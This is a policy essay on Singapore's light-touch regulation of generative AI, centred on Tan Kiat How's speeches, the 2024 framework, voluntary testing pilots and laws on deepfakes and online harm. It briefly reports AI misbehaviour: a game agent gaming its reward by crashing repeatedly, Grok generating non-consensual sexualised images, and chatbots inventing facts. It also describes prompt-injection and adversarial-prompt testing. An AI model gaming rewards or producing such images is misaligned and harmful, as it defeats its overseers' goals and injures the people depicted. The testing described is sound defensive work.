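# Tan Kiat How on generative AI risks and Singapore's practical, light-touch regulation

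## Tan's role and Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI

Tan Kiat How, Singapore's Senior Minister of State (SMS) for Digital Development and Information, wants the country to take full advantage of AI while putting safeguards in place against the harm it can do. That includes generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or code in response to a request. He set out this position in January 2025 in *Opening Address by SMS Tan Kiat How at the Artificial Intelligence Festival Asia*, where he argued that a small economy cannot ignore the changes AI brings.

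Singapore's government, in which Tan serves, has no single AI law. It relies on voluntary guidance and existing statutes, and writes new binding rules only for specific harms. This approach is usually called light-touch regulation.

Tan is a computer engineer by training, with degrees in computer engineering and economics from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, according to his speaker's biography for the Singapore FinTech Festival. He entered parliament in July 2020 as a People's Action Party member for East Coast. Parliament of Singapore's *Mr Tan Kiat How* lists his present offices: Senior Minister of State at the digital ministry since 13 June 2022, and at the Ministry of Health since 23 May 2025. (The digital ministry was the Ministry of Communications and Information, or MCI, until July 2024. It is now the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, or MDDI.)

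Tan's share of the ministry's work lies mostly outside AI rules. *Guest of Honour*, a biography from the Singapore International Cyber Week conference, lists his focus as cybersecurity and digital infrastructure. A second version lists it as the digital transformation of businesses, especially small ones. In 2023, members of parliament put their questions about governing AI to his minister, Josephine Teo.

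Tan was involved in Singapore's first AI guidance as an official. From January 2017 to June 2020 he ran the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency that writes the country's AI frameworks. He was also Commissioner of the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), so he headed both bodies when the first framework came out in January 2019. MCI's *New Chief Executive appointed to Infocomm Media Development Authority* (2020) credits him with having "guided" the PDPC's development of the framework, but it is a press release praising a departing chief executive and doesn't detail what he contributed.

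### Guidance before 2024

S Iswaran, then the minister, announced the 2019 framework at Davos. Its two guiding principles were that decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair to consumers, and that AI systems should be human-centric (IMDA, *Singapore releases Asia's first Model AI Governance Framework*, 2019). The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners described it as a voluntary, ready-to-use tool for organisations deploying AI at scale (*Singapore releases Asia's first Model AI Governance Framework for public consultation*, 2019). A second edition followed in 2020, along with a self-assessment guide and a compendium of use cases (IMDA, *Singapore and World Economic Forum driving AI Adoption and Innovation*). When the MP Leon Perera asked about binding rules in March 2020, MCI replied that it had no immediate plans for new laws because the technology was still nascent (MCI,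 2020).

By April 2023 ChatGPT was in wide use, and the European Union and China were both drafting AI rules. He Ting Ru, an opposition MP, asked whether Singapore was reviewing its approach, which areas it would regulate first, and when. Janil Puthucheary, another Senior Minister of State in the ministry, replied on the minister's behalf. He pointed to the existing framework, to forthcoming guidelines on personal data, and to AI Verify, a toolkit that companies use to test their own systems. He told Parliament that AI Verify had attracted over 500 companies, but the text from MCI (2023) gives the figure as over 50. He promised continued review but did not say which areas would be regulated first or when. The Leader of the Opposition's *Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence Governance in Singapore* (2023) reproduces the exchange from the official record.

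She then asked about scams that use cloned voices. Puthucheary objected to treating AI as "one thing". He said scams were a matter for the government's work on fraud, cybersecurity and crime, whether or not they involved AI. That argument is most of the case for regulating by harm instead of by technology, and Puthucheary, not Tan, made it in that sitting.

The ministry gave further reasons in replies without a named speaker. In May, MCI (2023) committed to updating its measures for developments like ChatGPT "where necessary and useful", and cited new guidelines that make public officers responsible for checking AI-generated drafts. In July, MCI (2023) called its approach "practical and risk-based" because AI was becoming a general-purpose technology, no one-size-fits-all regulation would suit it, and nobody could anticipate every risk. Teo gave the same reasoning in an answer MCI published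 in January 2024, *Stronger Frameworks for Ethical Use of AI Technology* (2024).

Meanwhile IMDA had drawn up a list of what was new about generative AI. It published AI Verify Foundation's *Generative AI*, a discussion paper, in June 2023 with the company Aicadium and the foundation, a body that Singapore set up to develop AI testing tools. The paper covers six risks:

- Mistakes and "hallucinations", meaning false answers that sound authoritative and carry no measure of uncertainty. Models had already given convincing but wrong replies to medical questions and invented stories of sexual harassment.
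- Loss of privacy and confidentiality. Large models can memorise training records and repeat them, and Samsung employees had reportedly pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT.
- Disinformation, toxic content and cyber-threats at scale. Security researchers at Check Point produced an entire attack, from phishing email to malicious program, with plain English prompts and no code of their own.
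- Copyright disputes, such as Getty Images' lawsuit over the use of its photographs in the image generator Stable Diffusion.
- Bias that passes from a model into everything built on it. For "African worker" image generators tended to produce ragged clothes and primitive tools, and for "European worker" happy, affluent people.
- Values and alignment, or the difficulty of giving a machine the right objective. In one of OpenAI's experiments a game-playing agent crashed itself over and over because crashing earned points.

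### The nine dimensions

Heng Swee Keat, then Deputy Prime Minister, launched the framework for generative AI on 30 May 2024 at Asia Tech x Singapore, an annual technology event. IMDA and the foundation had consulted some 70 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and the US Department of Commerce, according to The Nation's *S'pore launches new governance framework for generative AI* (2024). At the same event series, Tan launched the Digital Enterprise Blueprint, a plan to help small and medium-sized firms adopt technology. The plan should benefit 50,000 of these firms over five years, according to PR Newswire's *Singapore Prepares Ahead to Leverage Artificial Intelligence for a Better Future* (2024).

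The AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* has nine "dimensions". Most of its advice is for governments, model developers (who train the models) and application deployers (who use them to build products for the public).

The framework starts with accountability, because several firms are usually involved in bringing a model to its users, and each can blame another. It proposes that firms divide responsibility in advance, according to how much each controls. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services already do this by specifying which security controls are theirs and which are the customer's. Model developers should lead because they know their systems best. Deployers who use open-weights models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, should get them from reputable platforms to lower the risk of tampered copies. For harm that still occurs, IMDA and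 the foundation suggest indemnities, updated liability law and perhaps no-fault insurance, which pays out regardless of who caused the damage. They acknowledge in a footnote that the details of how to divide responsibility still need to be worked out.

The framework's data dimension covers models trained on poor-quality, private or copyrighted material. It recommends that developers label their training data consistently and clean it, and that governments explain how existing personal data law applies to AI training, including when a company needs consent. Governments could also assemble representative datasets in languages with little text online. The framework takes no side on copyright. It presents rights holders' call for payment and licensing alongside the argument that training copies no creative expression, and recommends dialogue.

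Trusted development and deployment, the most practical of the nine, answers both harmful or false output and the public's inability to see what a company has done about it. Developers should fine-tune models on human feedback. Deployers should assess the risks of their particular use, filter what goes in and comes out, and cut hallucinations with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up trusted documents and draws its answer from them. Both should then disclose what they did on something like a food label, covering:

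- training data and infrastructure
- test results and safety measures
- known risks and intended use
- protection of users' data

According to the framework, benchmarks (fixed sets of questions) and red teaming (people trying to break the model) "still fall far short" of a robust assessment. For models that could affect national security or society, it says governments should set risk thresholds above which extra oversight applies.

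The framework recommends incident reporting because no software is foolproof. Developers should let outsiders report flaws and then fix them within a set time, which is customarily 90 days in cybersecurity. Companies should also have a process for reporting actual incidents, and should notify the public and the government if an incident is grave enough. This requires a definition of a "severe" incident, which the framework leaves open. As a reference point, it cites the EU's AI Act, which gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report events such as a death or serious damage to health.

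The section on testing and assurance in the Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI addresses the concern that developers evaluate their own systems. Assurance means testing a system and reporting the results so that others can judge whether to trust it. Under the framework, companies should use independent testers, while governments and industry bodies should agree on common testing methods and eventually accredit testers. Singapore's own testing programmes followed in 2025.

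Security here means protecting the model itself from attack. Ordinary firewalls restrict traffic to known patterns, which does little to stop an attack written in plain English. Developers should build security into every stage of their work, tailor input filters to the field where the model is used, and look for ways to detect malicious code hidden inside a model.

Content provenance addresses deepfakes and misinformation through watermarks, which hide a mark in the content, and cryptographic records of where a file came from and who edited it. Publishers and platforms should display this information, and policymakers should help the public understand it. According to the framework, only the company that embedded a watermark can read it, online tools can strip provenance data, and malicious users may exploit the labels to make fakes look authentic.

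The framework's section on safety and alignment research addresses the gap between what models can do and what people know about controlling them. It covers both present risks, such as bias, and future catastrophic risks, and calls for more investment and for cooperation among national AI safety institutes. Suggested research includes early testing for dangerous abilities such as autonomous replication.

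The last dimension, AI for public good, responds to unequal access, job losses and AI's use of energy and water, which are hardly risks in the same sense as those in the other dimensions. The framework recommends that governments teach people to use chatbots safely and spot deepfakes, help small firms adopt AI, and work with industry to retrain workers. It also recommends that developers and equipment makers work on efficient computing.

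### What binds and what does not

The framework is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no rule, although data protection, safety and competition law still apply to AI. *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (Chambers and Partners, 2026) still listed it among Singapore's voluntary guidance, which by then also covered AI agents (systems that take actions with limited human direction).

Several of the recommendations would need legislation to have force. The framework suggests considering a lighter burden of proof for claimants, but a court could not apply one on that basis alone. A general duty to report severe incidents and compulsory oversight of models above a risk threshold would also need legislation. On provenance, IMDA and the foundation expect that technical tools will need "enforcement mechanisms" alongside them. The threshold was still in question two years later, when the MP Alex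 Yeo asked MDDI in July 2026 what risk factors would make a high-risk use of AI warrant regulation (MDDI, 2026).

In a hypothetical case, a furniture shop builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model. A customer asks the chatbot about returns and reads that she has 60 days, when the shop's limit is 14. She buys a sofa and tries to return it after a month, but the shop refuses.

Before launching its chatbot, a shop that followed the framework would have agreed with the model's developer on who was responsible for which safeguards. It would have read the model's "food label" for intended use and known weaknesses, and considered what could go wrong in this job. Retrieval is the obvious technical step, since a chatbot that draws on the shop's returns policy is much less likely to invent one. The shop would also have tested the chatbot on questions about its own goods and terms,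 which a general benchmark would not cover, and perhaps hired an outside tester.

After the complaint, the shop should log the incident, find the fault and correct it. Nobody has set the threshold for also notifying the government, but one wrong returns period falls far below the EU's definition of a serious incident. To cover the customer's loss, the framework suggests indemnity and insurance, which help her only if one of the companies has arranged them.

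It cannot compel any of this. The developer can choose not to publish a label, the shop can skip the tests, and it does not require either to report the error or compensate her. She would have to rely on existing contract and tort law (tort covers civil wrongs such as negligence), which Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025) confirms still applies where AI causes harm. How tort law will apply is uncertain. Mondaq's *Comparative Guide* states that there was no known reported case in which Singapore's courts had needed to decide the question.

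### Tan's own remarks in 2023 and 2024

Tan spoke about generative AI several times in these two years, mostly about its uses and rarely about how to govern it. His earliest warning is in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How at CISO Singapore* (22 August 2023), where he told cybersecurity leaders that generative AI was making attacks more sophisticated and letting attackers work at scale. He said ChatGPT could help develop exploits quickly. He proposed improving security through certification marks, product labels and subsidised advice for small firms, but did not propose rules for AI models.

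Tan came closest to a statement on AI governance on 31 October 2023, at an industry forum on digital trust. In *Opening Address by SMS Tan Kiat How at the SGTech Global Future Series* (2023), he said that AI could undermine trust online, that models should not discriminate, and that governance frameworks "should preserve space for innovation". He named the 2019 framework and AI Verify as the means. The rest of the speech was about scams, skills and a new advisory panel, but this short passage contains both parts of the position he restated in 2025.

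In parliament on 10 January 2024, in *Speech by SMS Tan Kiat How on Building an Inclusive and Safe Digital Society* (2024), Tan spoke about digital inclusion and explicitly left trust and safety to Teo. He told members not to be "overly fearful" of AI, arguing that the real contest was over which economy could use technology better. His budget speech of 1 March, *Speech by SMS Tan Kiat How at the Committee of Supply Debate 2024*, was about adoption. He announced a pilot that gave small firms access to 13 generative AI products, and a scheme for larger companies to develop their own.

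Tan gave three more speeches after the launch of the 2024 framework, but he didn't mention it or use the phrase "light touch" in any of them. On 13 July, in *Speech by SMS Tan Kiat How at the Singapore Press Club* (2024), he spoke of misinformation and AI-powered deepfakes, and said audiences would accept AI in the newsroom so long as professionals used it under editorial oversight. On 30 September he opened a research centre for medical AI. In *Opening Address by SMS Tan Kiat How at Launch of Centre* (2024), he described Singapore's "pragmatic attitude" to technology as clear-eyed about trade-offs. He said medical AI required accurate diagnosis, transparency, training data that represents the whole population, and protection for patients' records.

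In the last, *Speech by SMS Tan Kiat How at Launch of the DBS Spark GenAI programme* (2024), delivered on 29 November, he praised Far East Flora, a plant retailer whose old customer-service chatbot had passed so many queries to staff that they spent up to 21 working hours a week answering them. A generative AI replacement cut those hours by 67 per cent. He urged other firms to follow, and to use the technology "wisely, responsibly and safely". He did not say how a shop should test such a chatbot or what it should do when the answers are wrong.

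## 2025: the case for voluntary testing over a general AI law

In his speeches of 2023 and 2024, Tan said little about how a company should check a generative AI system before relying on it. He addressed this on 29 May 2025 at ATxSummit, the main conference of Asia Tech x Singapore. In *Opening Keynote by SMS Tan Kiat How at ATxSummit Day 2*, Tan (2025) said that "trust is a business risk" because a company becomes less competitive when its customers hesitate. By this reasoning, companies have their own reason to test, and the government can help by making testing easier. He did not argue for or against legislation.

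### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

Tan's main evidence was the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation had launched in February. It paired organisations that use generative AI with specialist testing firms. He said it involved more than 30 companies across 8 jurisdictions and 10 sectors. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) lists 17 organisations with an application to test and 16 testers. About half of the 33 were in Singapore and the rest were in eight other jurisdictions, making nine jurisdictions in total.

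Each application had to be in use or intended for use, and had to run on a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) or a similar model that also handles images or sound. The testers had to come from outside the organisation. They tested the whole application, because a model that works well alone can still fail when connected to a hospital's or bank's records and software. Twelve of the 17 applications were for staff and five for customers or the public.

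Tan drew four lessons from the pilot. One was that the risks of an AI system depend on how it is used. The makers of a customer-service chatbot for Malaysia worried about offending religious and racial sensitivities, while the company behind a tool for screening job candidates worried about unfair bias. Another was that companies have to make their own test data because few have suitable data already. AI Verify Foundation recorded this as a major difficulty in 13 of the 17 cases.

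He also advised care in using one language model to mark another's answers. Most testers did this because reading thousands of replies by hand is impractical, but people still have to check the results. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025), on the test of Changi Airport's chatbot, describes three or four rounds of adjustment before the automated judges applied the criteria that the testers had agreed with the airport.

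Tan's remaining lesson was to test a system's internal steps as well as its output. A test at Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital, shows why. The hospital had built an application to read a patient's colonoscopy and tissue reports, extract eight facts such as the number and size of polyps, and recommend follow-up under American guidelines. It hoped to use the application widely without a person verifying every summary. According to AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025), the hospital also doubted the off-the-shelf score it had been using to grade the summaries.

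SoftServe, a consulting firm, took about 100 anonymised past reports for which specialists had supplied the correct facts and recommendations. It compared the application's facts, and then its recommendations, with the specialists'. SoftServe also wrote the guidelines as a computer program to check whether each recommendation followed from the facts the application had extracted.

In some cases the recommendation was right although the facts were wrong, so a test of only the final recommendation would have passed them. Several criteria can lead to the same recommendation, so an error in one may make no difference for one patient but matter a good deal for another. The work took about 30 hours. The hospital and SoftServe kept the accuracy scores confidential. AI Verify Foundation acknowledged that 100 reports could not capture the variety in such documents and suggested checking 1,000 to estimate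 accuracy in real use.

IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see any test results from the pilot. They learned how companies test, which was their aim, but not how many applications did badly.

Tan told his audience that the turnout "shows that businesses want to get GenAI adoption right", but it is evidence only about the roughly 30 organisations that volunteered. Half of them took part as testers, and they sell testing services. A company that released a chatbot without thinking of testing it would not have joined, and one that expected to fail probably would not have either. So the pilot cannot show how many companies would test voluntarily, or whether a legal duty would get better results. It is much more useful as a study of how to test, since unwilling companies would run into the same difficulties.

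The pilot became a permanent "sandbox" in July 2025, according to the OECD. Each test there lasts up to three months and ends in a published case study or report.

### The Starter Kit and Project Moonshot

On the day of the keynote, IMDA also released a draft Testing Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines for companies that want to test an application but don't know where to begin. IMDA took comments on the draft until 25 June, according to The Straits Times' *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*. The draft covered four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, disclosure of private data, and adversarial prompts, which are instructions written to bypass an application's safeguards. The final version, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), added the risk of bias in decision making.

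The kit is mainly for testing an application after the developer has built it and its safeguards, but before anyone uses it. The developer first decides which risks matter, how much testing they need and what score would be good enough. It then tests the application's answers and, particularly where the answers are poor, the parts that produced them, such as the filters or the document search. Finally, it compares the results with its thresholds and decides what to fix. IMDA sets no universal pass mark, because a medical diagnosis needs more accuracy than a reply to a general customer enquiry.

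Companies can run some of the tests on Project Moonshot, the foundation's free testing software. Tan announced that seven baseline tests were available there, but did not name them. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists a larger set, grouped by the draft's four risks. These are examples:

| Risk | What one of the tests consists of | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | True-or-false and multiple-choice questions about Singapore, such as its public housing and transport | 276 |
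| Undesirable content | Prompts that check whether the application will help with or encourage violent crime | 100 |
| Data disclosure | Prompts that try to draw out private information | 100 |
| Adversarial prompts | "Prompt injections", which try to override the application's instructions | 251 |

A Moonshot user connects an application, picks a risk and chooses how many prompts to send. Another language model marks any open-ended answers. Moonshot then produces a grade from A to E and a file with every answer and its mark. *AI Verify Foundation's Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* says users must decide what grade is acceptable.

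Ready-made tests like these are the easiest to run, but testers in the pilot rarely used them except to check for offensive or harmful content. The furniture shop's chatbot could get an A on a test of its knowledge of Singapore and still invent a returns period. The kit explains how to write tests for a particular business, but that takes more work than running a ready-made one.

### Tan's speeches in autumn 2025

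Tan spoke about regulation more directly on 8 October, in *Opening Address by SMS Tan Kiat How at Tech Week Singapore 2025* (Tan, 2025). He said he did not think "any country has found the perfect solution", and that each was working from its own circumstances. He said Singapore wanted regulations that support innovation, with "sensible guardrails" against irresponsible use, and that the government had to work with industry because it would not know all the answers. His example was the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the financial regulator, which had developed AI principles with the industry. Banks can use a software toolkit to check their systems against those principles.

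In the same speech, he said Singapore was "prepared to make legislation when needed", once there were clearly risks to manage. He did not say what evidence would make a risk clear enough, so it is hard to tell from the speech when a voluntary measure would have failed.

His next two speeches were to foreign business groups. On 28 October, Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How at AmChamSG Balestier Series*, argued that "only with proper guard rails in place can proper innovation happen". He compared AI companies to carmakers, who compete to build the fastest car but work together on road safety. On 26 November, in *Opening Address by SMS Tan Kiat How At EuroCham AI Summit 2025*, Tan (2025) told the European Chamber of Commerce that AI was like driving down a mountain path with a sharp turn ahead, where guard rails and speed bumps must be in place before the driver reaches the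 turn. The dangers he named were technology dividing people and people being left behind.

The European Union's ambassador was at that event, but Tan did not compare Singapore's approach with the EU's AI Act there or in the other two speeches. His comparisons with guard rails, speed bumps and car safety standards illustrate well why AI needs safeguards, but drivers cannot opt out of a guard rail or a speed bump, and car safety standards are usually law. The comparisons therefore don't help explain why AI safeguards should be voluntary, as the ones he went on to describe to the Europeans were.

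### Five reasons for having no horizontal AI law

A horizontal AI law is a single statute covering AI across all sectors, such as the EU's AI Act. ETHOS's *Governing AI* (2025), an unsigned article written for Singapore's public officers, makes the fullest official case against passing one now. Its several arguments are better considered separately, because Tan has made only some of them and they are not equally strong.

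**Risks vary by use.** The article rejects a "one-size-fits-all approach", as the ministry had done in 2023. Tan has also said that risks depend on the use, but he was advising companies on what to test, not arguing against a general law. The variation in risk is a good reason not to demand the same accuracy from a hospital and a furniture shop, but it is not a reason to reject a general duty to test. Parliament could make the Starter Kit's steps compulsory by requiring every company to identify its own risks, set thresholds, test against them and keep a record. The EU's Act also treats uses differently, with its strictest duties applying to high-risk systems.

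**Existing laws already apply.** The ETHOS article gives the example of false news online, which the government can order people to correct whether or not AI produced it. Guidelines on fair employment likewise hold employers responsible for biased decisions that come from an AI model. Puthucheary made a similar argument in 2023, but Tan did not make it in the keynote or the autumn speeches. The argument works best for harms that somebody can see and trace. A job applicant rejected by a biased model may never find out that there is anything to complain about. The article concedes that dealing with harm is one thing and preventing it through proper design is "quite another".

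**Testing methods are immature.** The article calls AI testing technologies "nascent" and warns against passing laws that prove impractical or unenforceable. MDDI cited immature testing standards in a February 2026 parliamentary reply. Tan's closest remark, about legislating when the risks are clear, is more about knowing the risks than about how to measure them.

The airport test supports this argument. PRISM Eval, a Paris firm, sent the chatbot about 27,000 hostile prompts and measured how many steps it took to get an undesirable answer. But AI Verify Foundation found no accepted threshold for a "sufficiently robust" public chatbot, so the airport had to go by its own expectations. A regulator who wanted to set a pass mark would have had the same problem. Anyone who relies on voluntary tests has it too, because a published score is not very reassuring if nobody knows what a good score is.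 Some legal duties would need no pass mark, such as a duty to report serious incidents or to disclose which tests a company had run. Participants in the pilot asked for common standards and accreditation of testers, which would help both voluntary and compulsory testing.

Tan himself argues that firms need room to innovate. He said in 2023 that governance frameworks should leave space for innovation, and he repeated the argument at Tech Week. In the keynote he promised help that businesses could take up "on their own terms and at their own pace". A voluntary system spares a small firm the cost of proving compliance. But Tan also holds that guardrails make innovation possible, and a well-designed law might do that too. The case depends on the size of the costs and benefits, and neither Tan nor the ETHOS article estimates what a general law would cost companies in Singapore.

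**A small country needs rules that work with others'.** *Governing intelligence* (Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde, 2025) explains this argument best. Singapore imports more technology than it exports, and the United States, the EU and China regulate AI differently, so Singapore may avoid a direct clash with any of them by not setting hard rules. The ETHOS article makes a related case for "interoperable" rules, which companies can follow in several countries without starting again. Tan used the same word in his keynote, and at AmCham he called for cooperation on guardrails, but he did not say that an AI law would get in the way. That would depend on the law, since a binding one that accepted tests done to a foreign standard could still cause little friction.

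### The "light touch" and its critics

At Davos in January 2025, a Bloomberg journalist suggested that Singapore was "pretty relaxed" about AI. Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong replied that the country had a "very light touch in terms of regulation" but also an elaborate code of conduct. Manoj Harjani, a research fellow at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, opens an essay with this exchange. Tan did not use Gan's phrase in his keynote or in the three autumn speeches.

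In *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?*, Harjani (2025) doubts that existing laws and voluntary guidelines are enough for the more serious risks. He thinks Singapore will find it harder to stay open to both American and Chinese technology, and that job losses and scams will put domestic pressure on the government. His most specific complaint is that discussions of AI governance focus on accidental harm, such as bias, and neglect deliberate attacks. The Starter Kit partly addresses this, since adversarial prompts are among the risks it covers. But it is for applications that generate text, while Harjani's examples are self-driving vehicles and face-recognition systems that control access to buildings. He expects regulation to tighten but does not propose a general AI law.

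*A Difficult Act to Maintain*, a response published in Issues in Science and Technology by the director of the Centre for Digital Law at Singapore Management University, calls the light touch "a political and economic settlement". It argues that Singapore goes easy on technology firms because the country benefits from the flow of capital and technology, and that talk of flexibility and innovation obscures this choice. It also disputes that innovation needs protection from government, citing decades of public funding for AI and computer chips, and suggests "hardening" the rules sector by sector.

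The response cites no document or decision showing that this was the government's motive. But the economic interest is clear, since Tan often invites foreign companies to set up AI centres in Singapore. An approach that suits the economy can still be good at preventing harm, so the criticism is strongest as a reason to ask who is harmed when voluntary measures fail.

Allen and his co-authors are more sympathetic, but they also see a problem with accountability. They point out that Singapore has no product liability law, so a person injured by an AI system has to rely on sale-of-goods law, contract or tort. They also report a comparison that checked six jurisdictions' generative AI rules for 15 governance processes. Singapore did well on testing models and was the only one to cover toxic output fully, but it had significant gaps in five areas, including users' rights and control over their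 data. The count is rough because they list one process both as partly covered and as a gap. Still, the pattern fits a government that has focused on testing, which helps companies find faults but does less for people already harmed by them.

Lim How Khang, who teaches law and computer science at the same university and had commented on a draft of Allen's article, published the most developed defence in August 2026. *Assurance as Infrastructure* describes a model with three parts: existing laws that regulators enforce, narrow new laws that Parliament can pass within weeks, and assurance, much of which is not legally binding. As evidence of enforcement, Lim cites S$1 million in fines over a case at SingHealth, a public healthcare group, and S$27.45 million in penalties against nine financial institutions, though he presents neither as an AI case. Assurance lets companies show that their systems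 are safe and lets regulators find out what works before making anything compulsory.

Lim expects some voluntary practices to effectively become requirements as government buyers, insurers and business customers start to ask for test results. That would address much of the worry about firms that never volunteer. But it depends on those customers being able to see the results, which companies in the pilot could keep private.

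He also accepts that better testing won't remove one limit of assurance. Assurance works through the company that deploys an AI system in Singapore, such as a bank or a clinic, because a regulator can hold that company responsible. There may be no such company if a fault lies in the underlying model, or if someone abroad uses AI to launch a cyberattack. Lim leaves those risks to the cybersecurity and security agencies, or to future legislation.

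## How particular harms were regulated, 2024 to September 2026

Singapore has passed several narrow laws on AI instead of a general one. At Davos in January 2024, Josephine Teo, Tan's minister, described AI regulation as a spectrum. She put deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound of a person) at the extreme end, where a law would probably be needed, as Chia (2024) reported in *Laws needed to rein in deepfakes, says Josephine Teo*. The binding rules on AI content since then have mostly followed that order. Hiring, banking and medicine are covered by guidelines, or by a law that has not yet taken effect.

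### Election deepfakes

The narrowest of these laws bans online election advertising that realistically shows a candidate saying or doing something they never said or did. It applies whether the maker used AI, Photoshop or spliced footage. The ban runs from the writ that starts an election to the close of polling. MDDI's *New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections* (2024) explains that the Returning Officer, who oversees the election, can order the person who published the material, a social media service or an internet provider to remove or block it. Anyone who disobeys faces a fine, prison or both. Candidates can ask for a review by declaring that the content is false, and a candidate who knowingly lies in that declaration also commits an offence.

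The ban has been in force since 22 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill (No 29/2024) entered into force*. It first applied in that year's general election, when it also protected prospective candidates who had paid their deposit and agreed to have their candidacy made public, as Chelvan and Chan (2025) reported in *Law banning deepfakes of candidates in place for first time in GE2025*.

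A deepfake of a candidate published a month before the writ falls outside the ban, and so does one of a public figure who isn't standing. The law on online falsehoods still covers both if they harm the public interest. In 2024 MDDI also promised a code of practice that would require some social media services to counter manipulated content all year round. MDDI (2026) did not mention that code when it listed its powers over deepfakes for Parliament in March 2026, but it did list powers to block "egregious" content and to act against foreign information campaigns. In the same reply, which has no named speaker, the ministry called its efforts "extensive but not enough" and asked citizens to be vigilant.

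### Online abuse and the Grok exchange

The Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, which Parliament passed in November 2025, deals with abuse of ordinary people. It lists 13 kinds of online harm, but only five are covered so far: harassment, stalking, doxxing (publishing someone's personal details to harm them), intimate image abuse and image-based child abuse. The Online Safety Commission opened on 29 June 2026 to handle these five, and the Ministry of Law's *The Online Safety Commission Begins Operations on 29 June 2026* (2026) sets out the procedure.

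Victims of intimate image abuse can go straight to the commission, but victims of harassment or stalking must first complain to the platform and give it 24 hours to respond. The Commissioner can then order the person who posted the material, the administrator of the group or the platform to stop the harm, and disobeying is a crime. Victims can also sue. If a claim over intimate images succeeds, the court must award at least S$5,000 per image, which helps people who cannot prove a financial loss. For the purposes of a lawsuit, a platform's duty to act begins when the victim sends it a formal notice.

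None of this was in force in early 2026, when Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, was producing sexualised images of people without their consent. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it. In Singapore, the MP He Ting Ru asked how many police reports there had been, what the government would do if X ignored its directions, and whether it would consider banning Grok. MDDI (2026) replied on 3 February that there had been no police reports as of January and that IMDA was "engaging X". The ministry noted that X had stopped the Grok account from making images of women and children in revealing clothing. It did not say what would happen if X failed to cooperate or whether the government would consider a ban.

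Three weeks later another MP, Cai Yinzhou, asked whether IMDA would require content filters and digital watermarks for high-risk AI tools, and how the ministry would audit models for compliance with the 2024 framework. MDDI (2026) replied that "testing standards and technical solutions" for AI risks were still developing, and that it would update its policies as they matured. It pointed to its existing online safety codes and to the Act that had not yet taken effect, but did not describe any audits.

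The ministry's reason is stronger for watermarks than for filters, because a rule requiring watermarks that only their makers can read might achieve little. But X had just restricted what images Grok would generate. The restriction may have let some images through that it was meant to block, and a regulator would have struggled to write a test for it, but the government could have required X to keep some restriction in place without waiting for an agreed standard.

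The new Act would give a victim of Grok-generated images much more recourse than she had in February, because she could have them removed and sue whoever posted them. Its duties on platforms, though, mostly concern material that is already online, and it doesn't require the maker of an image generator to build in a filter. The law firm HSF Kramer describes a bill, at its second reading in November 2025, that would make it a crime to use generative AI to produce intimate images of someone without consent, so the person who typed the request could be punished.

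### Scams

Singapore already uses the Online Criminal Harms Act against scams. Under the Act, online services that the government designates must detect and remove deepfakes that scammers use. K Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, described these requirements in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Capabilities to detect and prevent communications of real-time deepfake impersonations* (2026). The measures include verifying users and using facial recognition to find fakes.

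The MP who asked the question was worried about live impersonation of officials. For calls, Shanmugam instead pointed to a single number prefix for all government agencies, which the police would pilot later in 2026. A prefix helps people recognise a real official but doesn't detect a cloned voice on another number. He said the best defence was "a discerning public".

It is hard to tell how well the measures work against deepfakes in particular. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Reports and enforcement actions involving AI generated deepfake content*, Shanmugam explained that the police don't count reports of AI-generated impersonation because proving that a clip came from AI takes forensic work, which may be inconclusive and which an investigation may not need. That is reasonable for the police, who want to catch the scammer whatever software was involved, but it leaves Parliament without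 a figure for whether AI scams are growing faster than the measures against them.

### Hiring, finance and health care

The Workplace Fairness Act, which became law in early 2025, covers hiring, decisions during employment and dismissal. It protects workers from discrimination on grounds such as age, nationality, sex, caregiving responsibilities, race, religion and disability, according to Mothership's *New workplace fairness bill sets out procedures for workers in S'pore* (2025). It will take effect at the end of 2027, according to Tripartite Alliance's *Are You Ready for the Workplace Fairness Act?* (2026). The authorities can then issue directions and financial penalties, and workers can bring claims. Until then, the Tripartite Guidelines on Fair Employment Practices apply, and applicants can complain about a biased AI tool to the fair-employment watchdog.

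The law will take effect nearly three years after the vote. Lim How Khang's defence of the Singapore model relies on Parliament's ability to pass narrow laws within weeks, but a law doesn't protect anybody until it takes effect.

In finance, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted on AI risk guidelines from November 2025 and issued them on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Boards must oversee AI risks with clear lines of responsibility, and institutions must manage those risks throughout a system's life, including when another company supplies the AI. Benicia Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that the first parts take effect in October 2027 and the rest in October 2028. The guidelines are "supervisory expectations" rather than a statute, and each institution can fit them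 to its own risks. A bank still has good reason to follow them because MAS also supervises it, whereas a shop or recruitment agency has no such supervisor.

Health care has had voluntary AI guidelines since 2021. In March 2026 the health ministry published a second version for developers, deployers and users of medical AI, to be used alongside existing health legislation, as HSF Kramer notes. The guidelines are written for the health sector, and it is less clear who is responsible when a patient asks a general-purpose chatbot about her symptoms instead of going to a clinic.

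### Cybersecurity, and what Tan said himself

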